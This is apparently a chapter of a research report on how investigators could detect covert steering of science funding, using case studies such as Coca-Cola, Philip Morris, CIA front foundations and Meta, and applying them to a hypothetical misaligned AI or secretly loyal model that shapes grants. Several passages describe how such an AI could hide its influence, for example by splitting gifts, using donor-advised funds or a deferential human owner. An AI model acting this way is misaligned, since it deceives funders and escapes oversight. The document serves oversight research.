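| Route | People who would know about the steering | People who might notice part of it | Records outside the AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser to a funder | None | Staff who read the AI's summaries or shortlists | The funder's prompts and outputs, if it keeps them |
| Holder of money | None, or one or two people hired to act for the AI | The account's owner; staff at the bank and the charity | Payment records; letters from the charity to scientists |
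| Developer's own programme | None if the preference is the model's own; several managers if the company wants it | Staff who run the programme | Emails between the company and its grant holders |
| Secret loyalty | Whoever planted it, possibly one person | Engineers who train or test the model; the funder's staff | The same as for an adviser |

A developer's programme would be the easiest to investigate with the methods that worked on Coca-Cola. If its grant holders worked at public universities, a campaigner could request their correspondence with the company. The emails might show a manager discouraging an awkward topic. They probably wouldn't include the scores that the company's model gave to rejected applicants, because the company would keep those internally.

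An AI that held its own money might need someone to sign documents on its behalf. That person would be in a similar position to the insiders who spoke to Bloomberg, and a reporter who found a suspicious donation should look for the signer first.

If a model has a secret loyalty, the people most worth finding are at the company that trained it. An engineer might come across strange training data, or a colleague might ask them not to run a particular test. But very few people may have seen anything, and they might not know that a foundation was using the model to read grant proposals. The foundation's programme officer who noticed odd shortlists wouldn't know about the training data. Neither would have the whole story, whereas a single copy of Coca-Cola's proposal set out most of the company's plan.

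The adviser route leaves the least for a whistleblower to reveal. A programme officer might feel that the model was too critical of one subject, but a reporter would need evidence. The officer could collect it by writing their own assessments of, say, 40 proposals before reading the model's summaries, and saving both. If the summaries consistently raised doubts about one subject that the officer didn't share, outside experts could read the same proposals and judge whether those doubts were justified. This would take patience, and sharing confidential proposals might break the funder's rules.

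Records requests could help if the funder were a public agency, but the requester has to describe the records they want. Mitchell and McCambridge could list the alcohol industry's email addresses because they knew who might want to influence the institute. An AI adviser acting on its own preferences has no comparable outside correspondent, so a campaigner would have to ask for everything the system had written about a particular funding competition before having much reason to suspect it.

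The agency might refuse that request as too broad, as the CDC did with several of the requests about Coca-Cola. It might also withhold the model's instructions as confidential commercial information belonging to the AI company. Even if it released every summary, the campaigner would need the original proposals to judge them, and rejected applicants may not want their unpublished ideas made public. The most useful test would be to run the model again on altered proposals, but the federal law covers only records that already exist, so the agency would have no duty to run it.

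## Disclosure rules, tax filings and ownership registers

Researchers, charities, universities and companies have to file reports about money whether or not anyone suspects a problem, so an investigator can use these reports without an insider or a lawsuit. But each kind of report covers only one or two steps between a source of money and a scientist, and every intermediary adds a step.

| Record | What it shows | Where the trail stops |
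|---|---|---|
| Conflict-of-interest statement in a journal | Who paid for the study, and the authors' other recent ties | At the body that awarded the grant |
| Open Payments, the US register of payments to doctors | Payments from drug and device makers to named doctors and teaching hospitals | At other industries, and at charities that choose their own recipients |
| US charity tax returns | Grants to organisations, with amounts | At public charities, whose donors' names the public can't see |
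| US universities' foreign-gift reports | Foreign gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more in a year | At smaller sums, and often at American charities that pass on foreign money |
| Registers of beneficial owners | The people who own or control a company | At donors, who own nothing; in the US, at almost every domestic company |

### Reports by authors, companies and universities

At many medical journals, authors use a form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors to report who supported the study and what other relevant ties they have had in the past 36 months. A scientist whose career began with alcohol-industry grants ten years ago therefore doesn't have to mention them. Journals mostly take authors at their word, and undisclosed ties are common. Even an accurate statement can mislead, because authors name whoever awarded the grant, which may not be the source of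 the money. The winners of Huawei's prize could have named only the Optica Foundation.

A 2010 law requires manufacturers of drugs and medical devices to report what they pay doctors. A public website, Open Payments, lists these payments, so anyone can check a doctor's statement against the company's report. Manufacturers must also report money sent through a third party if they told the third party to pay a doctor. They don't have to report a gift to a charity that chooses its own recipients, as many funding intermediaries do. The law doesn't cover food, alcohol, tobacco or AI companies.

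Universities' foreign-gift reports would not have shown the Huawei money either, because a single $100,000 prize is below the reporting threshold and the universities thought the money came from an American charity.

### The money behind climate groups

Tax returns let an investigator follow money through several organisations. In the United States, a private foundation, which usually gets its money from one family or company, must publish its donors and its grants. A public charity, which is supposed to have broader support, must also publish its grants. It reports the names of its large donors to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), but it can remove them from the public copy of its return.

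The sociologist Robert Brulle used these returns in *Institutionalizing Delay* (2014), a study of American groups that opposed action on climate change. He identified 118 think tanks, advocacy groups and trade associations and found usable financial data for 91 of them. He combined their tax returns with a database of foundation grants and found that 140 foundations gave the groups 5,299 grants worth $558 million from 2003 to 2010.

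The 91 groups had a combined income of just over $900 million a year, so the grants Brulle could trace made up less than a tenth of it. Most of the groups also worked on other issues, and the returns don't show how much they spent on climate. The widely repeated claim that he found a billion dollars a year for climate denial is therefore wrong.

Brulle also found that the money was becoming harder to trace. Foundations linked to ExxonMobil and to the Koch family, who own a large oil and chemicals business, were prominent funders until about 2007, then largely disappeared from the records. Over the same period, DonorsTrust and its sister organisation Donors Capital Fund, which both run donor-advised funds, went from providing about 3% of the groups' foundation money to about a quarter.

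Suppose a family foundation gives $1 million to DonorsTrust and recommends that the money go to a particular think tank. The foundation's return lists a gift to DonorsTrust, and DonorsTrust's return lists a grant to the think tank among hundreds of others, but no public document connects the two. An individual donor leaves even less evidence, because personal tax returns are confidential.

The timing suggests that some donors switched to the hidden route. But the returns can't confirm this, because a donor-advised fund conceals which donor is behind each grant.

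Brulle and colleagues later extended the analysis to 2018. Climate Social Science Network's *Obstructing action* (2021) reports that 74% of contributions to the groups came from completely unidentified sources. The groups' annual funding rose from $357 million in 2003 to $808 million in 2018.

*‘Grassroots’ Pro-Industry Group Receives Millions in Sponsorship Money, Financial Records Show* (Noakes, 2026) uses financial records to examine Canada Action, which campaigns for oil and gas and describes itself as a grassroots movement. In 2024, the group received $15,604 in donations, 0.5% of its revenue, and more than $2.9 million in sponsorships. These figures undermine its claim to be a grassroots movement but don't identify the sponsors, so Noakes had to rely on earlier reports about two oil and gas companies for names.

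These groups mostly try to influence the public and politicians, so neither study measures the steering of scientific research agendas. The method would work equally well on a scientific society or a private research institute, since they file the same forms.

### How matching grants helped expose the CIA

In the 1960s, investigators traced CIA funding through secret intermediaries partly by matching sums of money. The agency was using foundations to support student groups, unions, publishers and academics without revealing that the government was paying. A U.S. Senate committee reported in 1976 that the CIA had helped set up a research institute at a major American university in 1951 and funded it for over a decade. A State Department official had asked for the institute to study political, economic and social change around the world. This is the closest known case of a government doing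 what the tobacco and sugar companies did, although the committee didn't examine whether the institute's scholars would have studied something else without the CIA's money.

The CIA often gave money to dummy foundations, which passed it to real ones, such as the J. M. Kaplan Fund. The real foundations then gave it to the groups the agency wanted to support. Time's *The Administration* called this a "triple pass".

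In 1964, while investigating tax-exempt foundations, Congressman Wright Patman noticed that there was suspiciously little tax information on the Kaplan Fund. The IRS told him in confidence about the fund's link to the CIA. According to a declassified CIA history, an agency official promised Patman more details but never supplied them. Patman lost patience and named the fund in an open hearing, along with eight organisations that had given it money.

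*How Patman Expose Died* explains that the public part of the foundations' tax form listed the grants they paid but not the money they received. This should have kept the dummy foundations hidden, but some of the real foundations filled in the form incorrectly and also listed the contributions they had received from the dummies.

Reporters from the magazine *Ramparts* then looked for matching amounts. They learned that the Rabb Foundation had given $6,000 to the National Student Association in 1964 and had received the same amount that year from the Price Fund, one of the eight organisations Patman had named. The Rabb Foundation had also received $15,000 from one suspicious foundation and soon passed the same amount to another. By following matches like these, the reporters traced the money back to a group of paper foundations run from law offices.

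An internal CIA study had warned in October 1966 that the public record was far more damaging than the agency had realised. The agency's grants stood out because they were large and concentrated in the small field of "international activities". A leader of the student association also confessed to *Ramparts*, and in February 1967 the State Department confirmed the story. The agency had been funding the association for 15 years.

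This success owed a lot to clerical errors and to indiscreet disclosures by the tax authority and a student. The government could also interfere with the evidence, as it did after Patman's hearing, when the IRS restricted access to the relevant files and began checking new returns before the public could see them.

A bill reproduced by the Cambridge Clarion would have made every tax-exempt organisation publish the sources of all its income. Congress has never required this, and public charities can still hide their donors. Matching a $6,000 payment into an intermediary with a $6,000 payment out would also be much harder now, because Fidelity Charitable, the largest provider of donor-advised funds, pays out more than $10 billion a year, and its donors can wait years before recommending a grant.

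### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

A funder can steer research even when everyone knows who is paying. In September 2017, the cigarette maker Philip Morris International (PMI) promised a new charity, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, about $80 million a year for 12 years. Meyer (2017), in *Philip Morris Pledges Almost $1 Billion to Anti-Smoking Fight*, noted that PMI was the charity's only contributor so far. The foundation published its agreement with PMI. Its tax returns up to 2023 showed no other funder, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*.

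The foundation's founding documents limited its purpose to supporting research on alternatives to cigarettes and on "tobacco harm reduction", which means moving smokers to less harmful products such as e-cigarettes and heated tobacco. PMI, which sells such products, had to keep paying only if the foundation left this purpose unchanged. Tobacco Tactics cites the McCabe Centre, a legal group that works on cancer prevention, which criticised the purpose for leaving no room for research on stopping people from taking up smoking or helping them quit without a substitute.

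In *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’s scientific outputs*, Legg, Clift and Gilmore (2023) followed the foundation for four years and compared more than 700 items, including articles, tax returns, grant lists and blog posts, with the Science for Profit Model. The research the foundation paid for stayed within the field set by the agreement and included examples of all seven kinds of "safe" research in the model. One survey, for instance, asked people whether they smoked after meals or with coffee, but not about cigarette advertising or packaging.

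This is good evidence that the money came with a research agenda, but weaker evidence that the agenda of tobacco research changed. Legg and colleagues didn't compare the foundation with an independent funder of harm reduction, and couldn't know what the foundation's grant holders would otherwise have studied. It is also unsurprising that a charity kept to its stated purpose. PMI had its main chance to steer the research when that purpose was written into the agreement, before the foundation had considered any proposals.

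Disclosure was also weaker further down the funding chain. Several articles didn't declare the foundation's support when published, and those that declared it often left out PMI. One major grantee set up several more organisations whose websites mentioned neither the foundation nor PMI. Some journals refuse research funded by tobacco companies, but editors can enforce such a rule only if they know that an unfamiliar organisation's money originally came from a tobacco company.

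The foundation denied that PMI's money affected its research. It argued that the company and its scientists had a "confluence" of interests because both wanted less harm from smoking. A company representative also said in The Nation Thailand's *Philip Morris Thailand denies involvement in activities of Foundation* that the tobacco industry was not allowed to influence how the foundation spent its funds.

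Most of this defence could be true. PMI had no need to interfere with individual grants if every permitted grant was in a field that suited it. Harm reduction may also save lives, and many scientists with no industry money support it. Legg and colleagues, who belong to a University of Bath group that has long criticised the industry, took no position on the products and did not claim that the foundation intended to help PMI. The claim of complete separation is harder to accept, because they found that a 2020 revision of the agreement changed "free from influence" to "free from improper influence" and explicitly allowed the foundation to exchange information with PMI.

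In September 2023, the foundation announced that it was ending the agreement with PMI. It changed its name to Global Action to End Smoking the following year.

### Who owns the company

If a charity's tax return names a company as the donor, the next step is to find out who owns the company. This has become harder in the United States. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 originally required a large share of American businesses to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Leddy's *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule* explains that supporters expected this to help authorities uncover shell companies used for crimes such as money laundering.

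In March 2025, the Treasury issued an interim rule exempting American companies from reporting their beneficial owners. It made the exemption permanent in August 2026 (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). FinCEN will delete the information it holds about Americans. Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners. The Treasury argues that the old rule burdened millions of law-abiding business owners and that dropping it doesn't endanger national security.

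The loss has a limited effect on investigations of research funding, because FinCEN's database was never open to the public and the law had always exempted tax-exempt charities. But a congressional committee or prosecutor who traces a gift to an anonymous Delaware company will now have one less way to identify its owners.

European rules on registration are stricter, but the registers have become less open. The EU gave the general public access to ownership registers in 2018, but its highest court struck this down in 2022 on privacy grounds, according to Transparency International EU's *European Union’s regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026). Under a 2024 directive, applicants for access must show a "legitimate interest" in fighting money laundering or related crimes. The law presumes that journalists, campaigners and academics who work on those subjects have such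 an interest.

Someone who studies the funding of science might not qualify for access, since paying for honest research isn't money laundering. Even qualified applicants have had trouble. Transparency International Ireland's *TI tested access to beneficial ownership registers in 14 EU countries* (2025) reports that Ireland turned down campaigners who requested access in all 14. Estonia restricted access to its register in July 2026. Since 10 November 2026, registers have had to answer requests within 12 working days, which they can extend by another 12.

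A separate EU regulation defines who counts as an owner. It applies from 10 July 2027, according to Hogan Lovells' *Changes in Beneficial Ownership rules under the new EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation*. A company's owners are anyone who holds at least 25% of the shares or votes, or who controls the company by other means. For a foundation, the register must list the founders, board members, beneficiaries and anyone else in control. It doesn't list a donor who fits none of these categories, even if the gift is large.

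### Looking for an AI in the records

Suppose an AI agent gained control of a large sum and used a company to fund research. The EU's rules define a beneficial owner as a natural person, so the company could not list the AI in the register as its owner. If it couldn't identify any human owner, it would have to explain why and name its senior managers instead. An investigator with access to the register could search for such entries and check whether any of those companies funded research. Most would probably be innocent, because a company with many small shareholders may have no one above the ownership threshold.

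A more careful scheme would have a human owner who left every decision to the AI. The register would correctly name the person with legal control but would not show that the AI was choosing the grants.

In the United States, a private foundation that took the company's money would have to name the company in its tax return. The investigator might not be able to trace the money further, but could look for the signs that exposed the CIA's network, such as new foundations that share an address or unusually large grants in a small field. An AI could avoid leaving these signs by splitting up its gifts and varying the amounts, or by using a donor-advised fund. This would take patience but little money. The CIA's network was already enormous when officials saw the problem, so they couldn't easily fix it, whereas an AI could plan for the problem from the beginning.

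None of these records would expose an AI that only advised an honest family foundation. The tax return would list the family, the directors and every grant, and the scientists would thank the foundation in their papers. All of this would be accurate, but no document would show that a model had drawn up the shortlist.

A secret loyalty would be just as hard to find this way, because the hidden beneficiary would not fund the grants and so would leave no payment to trace. The records would show if an AI company ran its own grant programme, but not whether managers or a model chose the winners.

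### Requiring funders to disclose AI use

A rule could require funders to publish which AI model they use, for which tasks and since when. These disclosures wouldn't reveal a biased model by themselves, but investigators could use them to decide where to look and which funders to compare.

In the earlier example, ten foundations each spend 20% of their money on a question, and seven of them then adopt a model that halves that share. If each foundation makes 50 equal grants a year, grants on the question at any one of the seven would fall from about ten to five. A foundation whose preferences hadn't changed would make five or fewer by chance in about 5% of years. Across all seven, the number would fall from about 70 to 35, which would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 years. Grants from the other three foundations would show whether interest in the question had fallen everywhere.

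Tax returns already list the grants needed for this comparison, but they don't show which foundations use the model. A difference between foundations that use it and those that don't wouldn't prove that the model was responsible, since foundations that adopt AI may have other things in common, such as staff who prefer certain subjects. But it would justify asking for the shortlists and rerunning the model on the original proposals.

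Some public funders already have a limited version of this duty. A US executive order of December 2020 told federal agencies to publish inventories of how they use AI. The Department of Health and Human Services has listed an NIH tool that suggests review groups for grant applications. An entry like this shows that a system exists and what it is for, but usually not how often staff follow its suggestions or which applications suffer as a result.

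Most funders' AI policies apply to people outside the funder, such as reviewers and applicants. In 2023, for example, the NIH barred its outside reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications, and a group of British funders told applicants to acknowledge any use of it. Neither policy requires a funder to disclose how its own staff use AI. The tax return for American private foundations has no question about AI, and no major private foundation appears to have committed itself to disclosing every use. Spain's "la Caixa" Foundation has voluntarily published an account of the AI it uses to screen biomedical proposals, which shows that a funder can describe its use of AI without revealing confidential applications.

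European applicants may have another way to find out, because EU data protection law entitles people to information about significant decisions that software makes about them without human involvement. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A scientist whose proposal never reached the committee could argue that the same reasoning applies to an AI shortlist, but it's unclear whether a court would agree.

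A useful disclosure rule would require a funder to record the exact version of the AI model it used and keep enough material for an investigator to rerun it. The product name would not be enough, because developers update their models and a foundation might buy grant-management software without knowing which company's model it runs on. The funder could publish a short summary and keep the confidential material for auditors.

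Such a rule would still miss a programme officer who pastes a proposal into a personal chatbot and asks whether it looks promising. The officer might not think of that as using AI to award grants, and the funder might never know.

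## Detecting steering in publication data

A foundation can keep accurate accounts while an AI model steers its grants, but the scientists it funds will still publish papers. If enough money moves toward one subject, the literature should eventually change, and anyone can count papers without access to the foundation's internal records.

To look for steering in publication data, an investigator collects a field's papers, links the authors to their funders, groups the papers by topic, and compares the topics of funded papers with those of independent ones. If a sponsor's funding is unrelated to topic, the papers it supports should be spread across topics in about the same proportions as the independent papers.

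### Sorting papers by topic

Researchers can assign topics by reading the papers, which is slow, or by using software that groups papers with similar wording. A third method, bibliographic coupling, groups papers by the references they share. The more references two papers share, the stronger the link between them. Two papers with 12 references in common are probably about the same subject, but a single shared reference may only mean that both use the same statistical method.

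Software builds a network from these links and divides it into clusters whose papers share more references with one another than with the rest of the field. A paper's reference list is complete when it is published, so coupling works even on papers too new to have been cited.

The clusters may be too coarse to reveal steering. A study of whether exercise prevents obesity and a study of whether sugar causes it could cite the same surveys of body weight and fall in the same cluster. A paper on harmless AI errors and a paper on models that conceal their aims could also share a cluster if both build on the same research about language models. Moving money from one topic to the other would then leave the size of the cluster unchanged.

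### Gaps in funding acknowledgements

Linking papers to funders usually starts with funding acknowledgements, which large databases collect automatically. Grassano, Rotolo and colleagues (2016), in *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements*, tested two of these databases by reading 7,510 British cancer papers from 2011. Web of Science, a commercial database, had funding data for about 93% of the papers that acknowledged a funder, while PubMed, the US government's free database of medical research, had it for less than half. Web of Science also listed funders incorrectly in about 32% of cases, and PubMed in about 75%.

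Web of Science began collecting acknowledgements only in August 2008. *Characterization, description, and considerations for the use of funding acknowledgement data* (Paul-Hus, Desrochers and Costas, 2016) found that the database concentrated on science journals at first, added social science journals in 2015 and left out arts and humanities journals. *Funding acknowledgment analysis* (Tang, Hu and Liu, 2016) found funding data for only 2,382 of about 1.5 million records from 2009 to 2014 that were outside the science index. Within the science index, 49% of records in English had funding data, compared with 0.04% of those in German.

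An investigator who didn't know this could mistake a change in the database for a change in funding. For example, a company that had paid for social science since 2010 would seem to have started in 2015. These figures are about ten years old and the databases may have improved, but an investigator needs older papers to establish what a field looked like before the steering began.

Even a perfect database would contain only what authors report about their funding. Earlier studies collected by Grassano and colleagues found that about 80% of malaria papers acknowledged a funder, compared with 54% of gastroenterology papers. Some of that gap probably reflects a real difference in funding, since some research needs more outside money, and some may reflect different habits of acknowledging funders. Authors also leave funders out, or credit a grant for work it didn't support so that the grant looks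 productive.

An honest and complete acknowledgement may name only the intermediary, as with Huawei's prize. A database would have listed a scientific society as the funder of the winners' papers. Likewise, it would give an investigator no reason to separate papers funded by an AI-advised foundation from independent ones.

### Who pays for which obesity trials

*Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* (Fabbri, Chartres and colleagues, 2017) examined 213 trials of dietary treatments for obesity, taken from 17 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation whose summaries of medical evidence often inform official guidelines. It compared the topics of 24 trials that acknowledged food industry money with those of 127 that had other funders, excluding trials paid for by drug companies and those with no known funder.

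They had predicted the differences based on what food companies sell. They expected the companies to favour research on single nutrients and to avoid research on highly processed food and on eating habits such as portion size or snacking in front of the television.

The results clearly supported only the prediction about eating habits. About a third of the industry-funded trials addressed eating habits, compared with about two thirds of the others, and chance would produce a gap that large only about 0.2% of the time. Two thirds of the industry trials addressed specific nutrients, but the difference from other trials was not statistically significant. Highly processed food was a topic in 25% of industry trials and 31.5% of the others, a gap that chance could easily produce.

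Twenty-four trials are too few to rule much out. The comparison would reliably have detected avoidance of processed food only if no more than one or two of the industry trials had mentioned it. Another 37 trials disclosed no funding source. If most of those had industry money, the number of industry trials would more than double, and any of the three results could change.

The eating habits result also has an innocent explanation. A company with a new fibre supplement wants to know whether the supplement works, while a university clinic may want to test everything it does for its patients at once. The company's trial might have displaced research on eating habits or added to what the field would have done anyway.

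In a second paper, *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda*, Fabbri, Chartres and Bero examined 121 observational studies of diet and obesity and found no significant difference in topics between funders. Few of the studies disclosed industry money, so a real difference could have gone unnoticed.

Fabbri's group then worked in the opposite direction, from the companies to the papers. *How food companies shape the nutrition research agenda* (Cambridge University Press) describes their search of ten large food and drink companies' websites for research projects. Only Coca-Cola and a research centre owned by Mars gave enough detail to trace. Their 37 projects led to 204 papers, 63 of which disclosed no link to the company, although some may have come from other work by the same scientists.

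The papers covered subjects that each company would want studied. Of the 24 papers from the Mars projects, 23 concerned nutrients, mainly because Mars was interested in compounds found in cocoa, and only one concerned physical activity. Physical activity was the most common subject in the Coca-Cola projects. An investigator who grouped the companies together as "food industry" would obscure the difference between their research agendas.

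### Checking Coca-Cola's list against the literature

Coca-Cola began publishing the names of researchers it had funded after newspapers exposed its support for the Global Energy Balance Network in 2015. In *Coca-Cola – a model of transparency in research partnerships?*, Serôdio, McKee and Stuckler (2018) compared these names with acknowledgements in Web of Science. They searched for the word "cola", discarded papers that thanked Pepsi-Cola or had no direct funding, and kept those that met the criteria Coca-Cola had used for its lists. That left 331 papers by 907 authors, only 42 of whom were among the 218 people the company had named.

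The raw comparison exaggerates the gap, because most of a paper's authors never hold the grant that paid for it. Serôdio and colleagues therefore removed every paper with at least one author named on the company's lists and emailed the corresponding authors for the rest. Of the 131 people they contacted, 14 confirmed receiving Coca-Cola money, 29 denied it, and more than half didn't reply. After these corrections, up to 471 authors on 128 papers were still missing from the lists. The number of missing grant holders is probably much lower, since many of the 471 were only co-authors.

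Serôdio and colleagues confirmed that 38 of the people on Coca-Cola's lists were academics whose papers in Web of Science never declared the company's money or any other conflict of interest.

Serôdio and colleagues used a topic model, software that sorts texts by the words that tend to occur together, to divide the abstracts of 389 Coca-Cola-funded papers into 20 topics. More than half of the papers fell under energy balance, physical activity, diabetes or obesity. This fits the company's plan to draw attention to exercise, but diabetes and obesity are also common subjects in nutrition research that Coca-Cola didn't fund. Serôdio and colleagues didn't run the model on independently funded papers, so they can't show that the share of Coca-Cola-funded papers on these topics was unusual.

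Their map of co-authorships may be more useful to an investigator. It linked scientists who had written Coca-Cola-funded papers together, and software divided them into groups. The core of the map closely matched a circle of academics whose emails with the company had become public through records requests. In another investigation, a reporter could use a map like this to decide whose emails to request first. But someone would still have to suspect a sponsor and know its name, because this map began with a search for "cola".

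### Hidden ties in social media research

In January 2026, Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues looked for industry ties that papers don't mention. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* covers 295 papers by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It counts a disclosable tie if an author had recently worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, received money from one of them, or written a paper with their staff. "Recently" means within the past three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*, in line with the journals' own rules.

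The researchers found disclosable ties in 49% of the papers, but a reader could have identified a tie from the paper itself in only 20%. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie.

This broad definition counts writing a paper with a Microsoft scientist the same as taking Meta's money to study Facebook, and collaboration was the most common kind of tie. The researchers checked every funding and employment tie by hand, but they haven't released their data because they couldn't adequately anonymize it. Bak-Coleman has called for journals to do their own audits and correct papers that broke their rules, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026).

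A broad definition may be necessary in this field because platforms offer more than money. Heiss and Freiling (2026) point out in *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research* that a nutrition scientist can usually analyse a soft drink without the maker's help, but a social media researcher often needs data that only the platform has. The platform can then influence the research question by deciding what to share. A scientist who received data but no money might have nothing to report in a funding acknowledgement.

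Bak-Coleman and colleagues used bibliographic coupling to divide the papers into five clusters. If ties were unrelated to topic, about 49% of the papers in each cluster should have had one. The clusters on mental health, political behaviour and social networks were close to that figure. Ties were more common than expected in research on why people share misinformation, and less common in research on how platforms work.

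The skew suits the companies, since studies of whether people would share a false headline focus on users' choices rather than platform design. But each cluster contained only 31 to 82 papers. In a cluster of 31, the share with ties could easily range from about a third to two thirds by chance.

Timing might also explain some of it. Industry ties became more common from 2020, so a topic that grew quickly after that would tend to have more of them even if no company cared about it. Scientists' training could matter too, if the physicists and mathematicians who model networks have less contact with the companies than psychologists do. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether industry ties changed scientists' interests or companies chose scientists whose interests already suited them.

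### The funding nobody can see

The same study offers a rare estimate of how much company funding is missing from public data. Academics' CVs often list grants that appear nowhere else. Bak-Coleman and colleagues looked up the CVs of academics who had edited the papers and counted each year in which a company had funded an editor. The funding appeared in published acknowledgements or the companies' public lists of awards for only 14% of those years.

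Suppose every funded year has a 14% chance of being visible, independently of all other years. An investigator relying on public data would then flag a researcher with one funded year 14% of the time. The figure rises to 53% for someone with five funded years and 78% for someone with ten. (In general, the chance for n years is 1 − 0.86ⁿ.)

This suggests that public data usually reveal a company's long-term partners but usually miss people who took its money once. A small early-career grant, like those that started the "snowball" of alcohol funding, would usually go unnoticed.

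The figures for longer careers may be too optimistic, because the years probably aren't independent. In the most extreme case, 14% of researchers always disclose their funding and the rest never do. The investigator would then flag only 14% of funded researchers, even after ten years. The 14% estimate is also uncertain, since it comes from a small group of editors and the study's plausible range is 5% to 25%. If the years were independent, that range would mean a 23% to 76% chance of flagging a funded researcher after five years.

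Hidden ties also make a real difference in topics look smaller, because some industry-funded papers end up in the independent group. Suppose that 49 of 100 papers have industry ties but the ties are visible in only 20, as in the social media study, and that 10% of the tied papers and 30% of the independent ones examine a product's harms. An investigator who relied on the papers' own statements would compare the 20 visibly tied papers with the other 80. Because those 80 include 29 with hidden ties, only about 23% of them would examine harms. The apparent gap would be 13 percentage points instead of 20, and the small number of visibly tied papers would make it harder to distinguish from chance.

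### What Meta's documents added

In October 2026, a lawsuit over harm to children led to the release of internal Meta documents. Meta had included lawyers in the discussions and claimed attorney-client privilege, as tobacco companies once did, but the judge rejected the claim. Law360 reports in *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* that the company wanted academics to "turn against" Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who links social media to poor mental health. Law360 also reports that Meta rebuffed its own staff's efforts to study the effects on teenagers.

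Other documents concern which questions scientists would ask. *It’s now official, tech is the new tobacco* (O'Connor, 2026) describes Meta's plan to work with the US National Academies on young people's mental health. Meta hoped to "greatly shape the nature of the questions they will explore". As a fallback, it considered working with another group and making sure the research excluded "product feature evaluations". *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Meta researchers asking whether the company's lawyers would accept a study with questions only about positive outcomes.

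These documents show intent, which the publication data could not. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher of science who co-wrote the January study, has an interest in seeing it confirmed, but the intent is clear from the quotations themselves. The documents don't show that the plans succeeded or that anyone's published research changed.

The documents also show a weakness in comparing clusters. They are mostly about mental health, one of the clusters where industry ties were about as common as expected. If a company steered scientists from asking whether its product harms teenagers to asking whether it helps teenagers make friends, the papers would stay in the mental health cluster. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only broad differences and that future studies should look for bias within topics.

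Guessing at someone's funding from their opinions can't replace looking within topics. A few days after the release, the psychologist Candice Odgers, who disputes Haidt's reading of the evidence, wrote that a newspaper had suggested Meta paid her and others to criticise him. In *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation* (2026), Odgers says Meta doesn't fund her research and has never approached her to influence what she says about it. A scientist can reach a conclusion that suits a company without the company's help, and a wrong accusation can damage an honest scientist's career.

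### How large a shift would have to be

Suppose an investigator can't tell which papers had a suspect funder and instead looks for a change in the whole field. The field publishes 10,000 papers a year on 50 topics of equal size, so each topic should have about 200. Even without steering, the count for a topic will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 14 papers.

The investigator wants an 80% chance of detecting a real shift and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. If they already suspect one topic and know which way it should move, steering has to add about 35 papers to that topic to be detectable. If they don't know the topic or the direction, they have to check all 50 topics for both increases and decreases. Testing each topic at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 92% of the time. Keeping the overall risk at 5% requires a much stricter threshold for each topic,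 which raises the detectable shift to about 58 papers.

Research topics also gain and lose papers for ordinary reasons, such as a new method or a frightening news story. Suppose this natural drift has a standard deviation of 20 papers, or a tenth of the topic's papers. The table gives the number of papers that steering would have to add or remove.

| What the investigator suspects in advance | Chance variation only | Chance and natural drift |
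|---|---|---|
| One topic, with a known direction | 35 | 61 |
| Ten topics, each with a known direction | 48 | 83 |
| Nothing | 58 | 101 |

The calculation assumes that papers are independent, that the investigator knows the normal size of each topic and assigns every paper to the right topic, and that steering affects only one topic. Real data would be messier. For example, a single laboratory may publish ten papers from one project, which makes the counts vary more and raises every figure in the table.

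A model that halves a topic's share of funding at seven out of ten foundations cuts the topic's money by 35%. If papers followed money in proportion, a topic with 200 papers would lose about 70. With natural drift, an investigator who already suspected that topic would detect the loss about 89% of the time, compared with only about a third of the time for one who suspected nothing.

It may also be hard to tell where money taken from one topic went. If the 70 papers were spread evenly over the other 49 topics, each would gain fewer than two. An AI that suppressed a topic this way would therefore cause a visible drop in that topic but no obvious gain in any other. If it instead promoted a topic by drawing evenly on the rest, the gain would be visible but the losses would be too small to see.

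Influence over a single funder would be nearly impossible to detect this way. The biased shortlist in the earlier example deprived research on concealment of about one grant a year. Suppose each grant leads to six papers, roughly the average for the Coca-Cola and Mars projects. The field would lose six papers a year on a topic that normally has 200. Even if there were no natural drift and investigators suspected the right topic from the start, the accumulated loss would take about 34 years to become detectable.

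Collecting more papers helps only a little. If the field were four times as large, chance variation would be half as large relative to a topic's size. But if drift remained a tenth of the topic, an investigator with no suspicions would still need a shift of about 44% to detect steering, compared with about 50% in the smaller field.

A comparison group would help more. If half of the papers came from funders known not to use the suspect model, and natural drift affected both halves equally, comparing the halves would remove the drift. The investigator could again detect a shift of about 35 papers in a suspected topic, or 58 in an unknown one. This would work only if funders disclosed which AI models they use, because hidden use would shrink the difference, just as hidden industry ties do.

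### When nobody knows who benefits

People investigating a company can start in the easiest row of the table because they know what the company sells. Coca-Cola would prefer research on exercise to research on sugar, and Meta would prefer research on users to research on its algorithms. Fabbri and colleagues could write down their predictions before counting anything.

An AI has no product line from which investigators could infer its interests. A misaligned AI might want less research on detecting hidden aims, so investigators could watch that topic. But a decline would be hard to interpret, because AI companies may also dislike that research, or scientists may have moved on to a better method. The AI might equally care about something no human would think to list. A model could also favour some subjects without serving any aim, for example because it prefers proposals with tidy timetables.

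Even a company's interests can be hard to guess. About a tenth of the papers from the Coca-Cola and Mars projects concerned research methods and integrity, such as whether reviews of sugary drinks had followed proper procedures. A sponsor might hope to use such work to cast doubt on unfavourable studies, but an investigator who looked only at papers on diet and exercise would have missed these papers.

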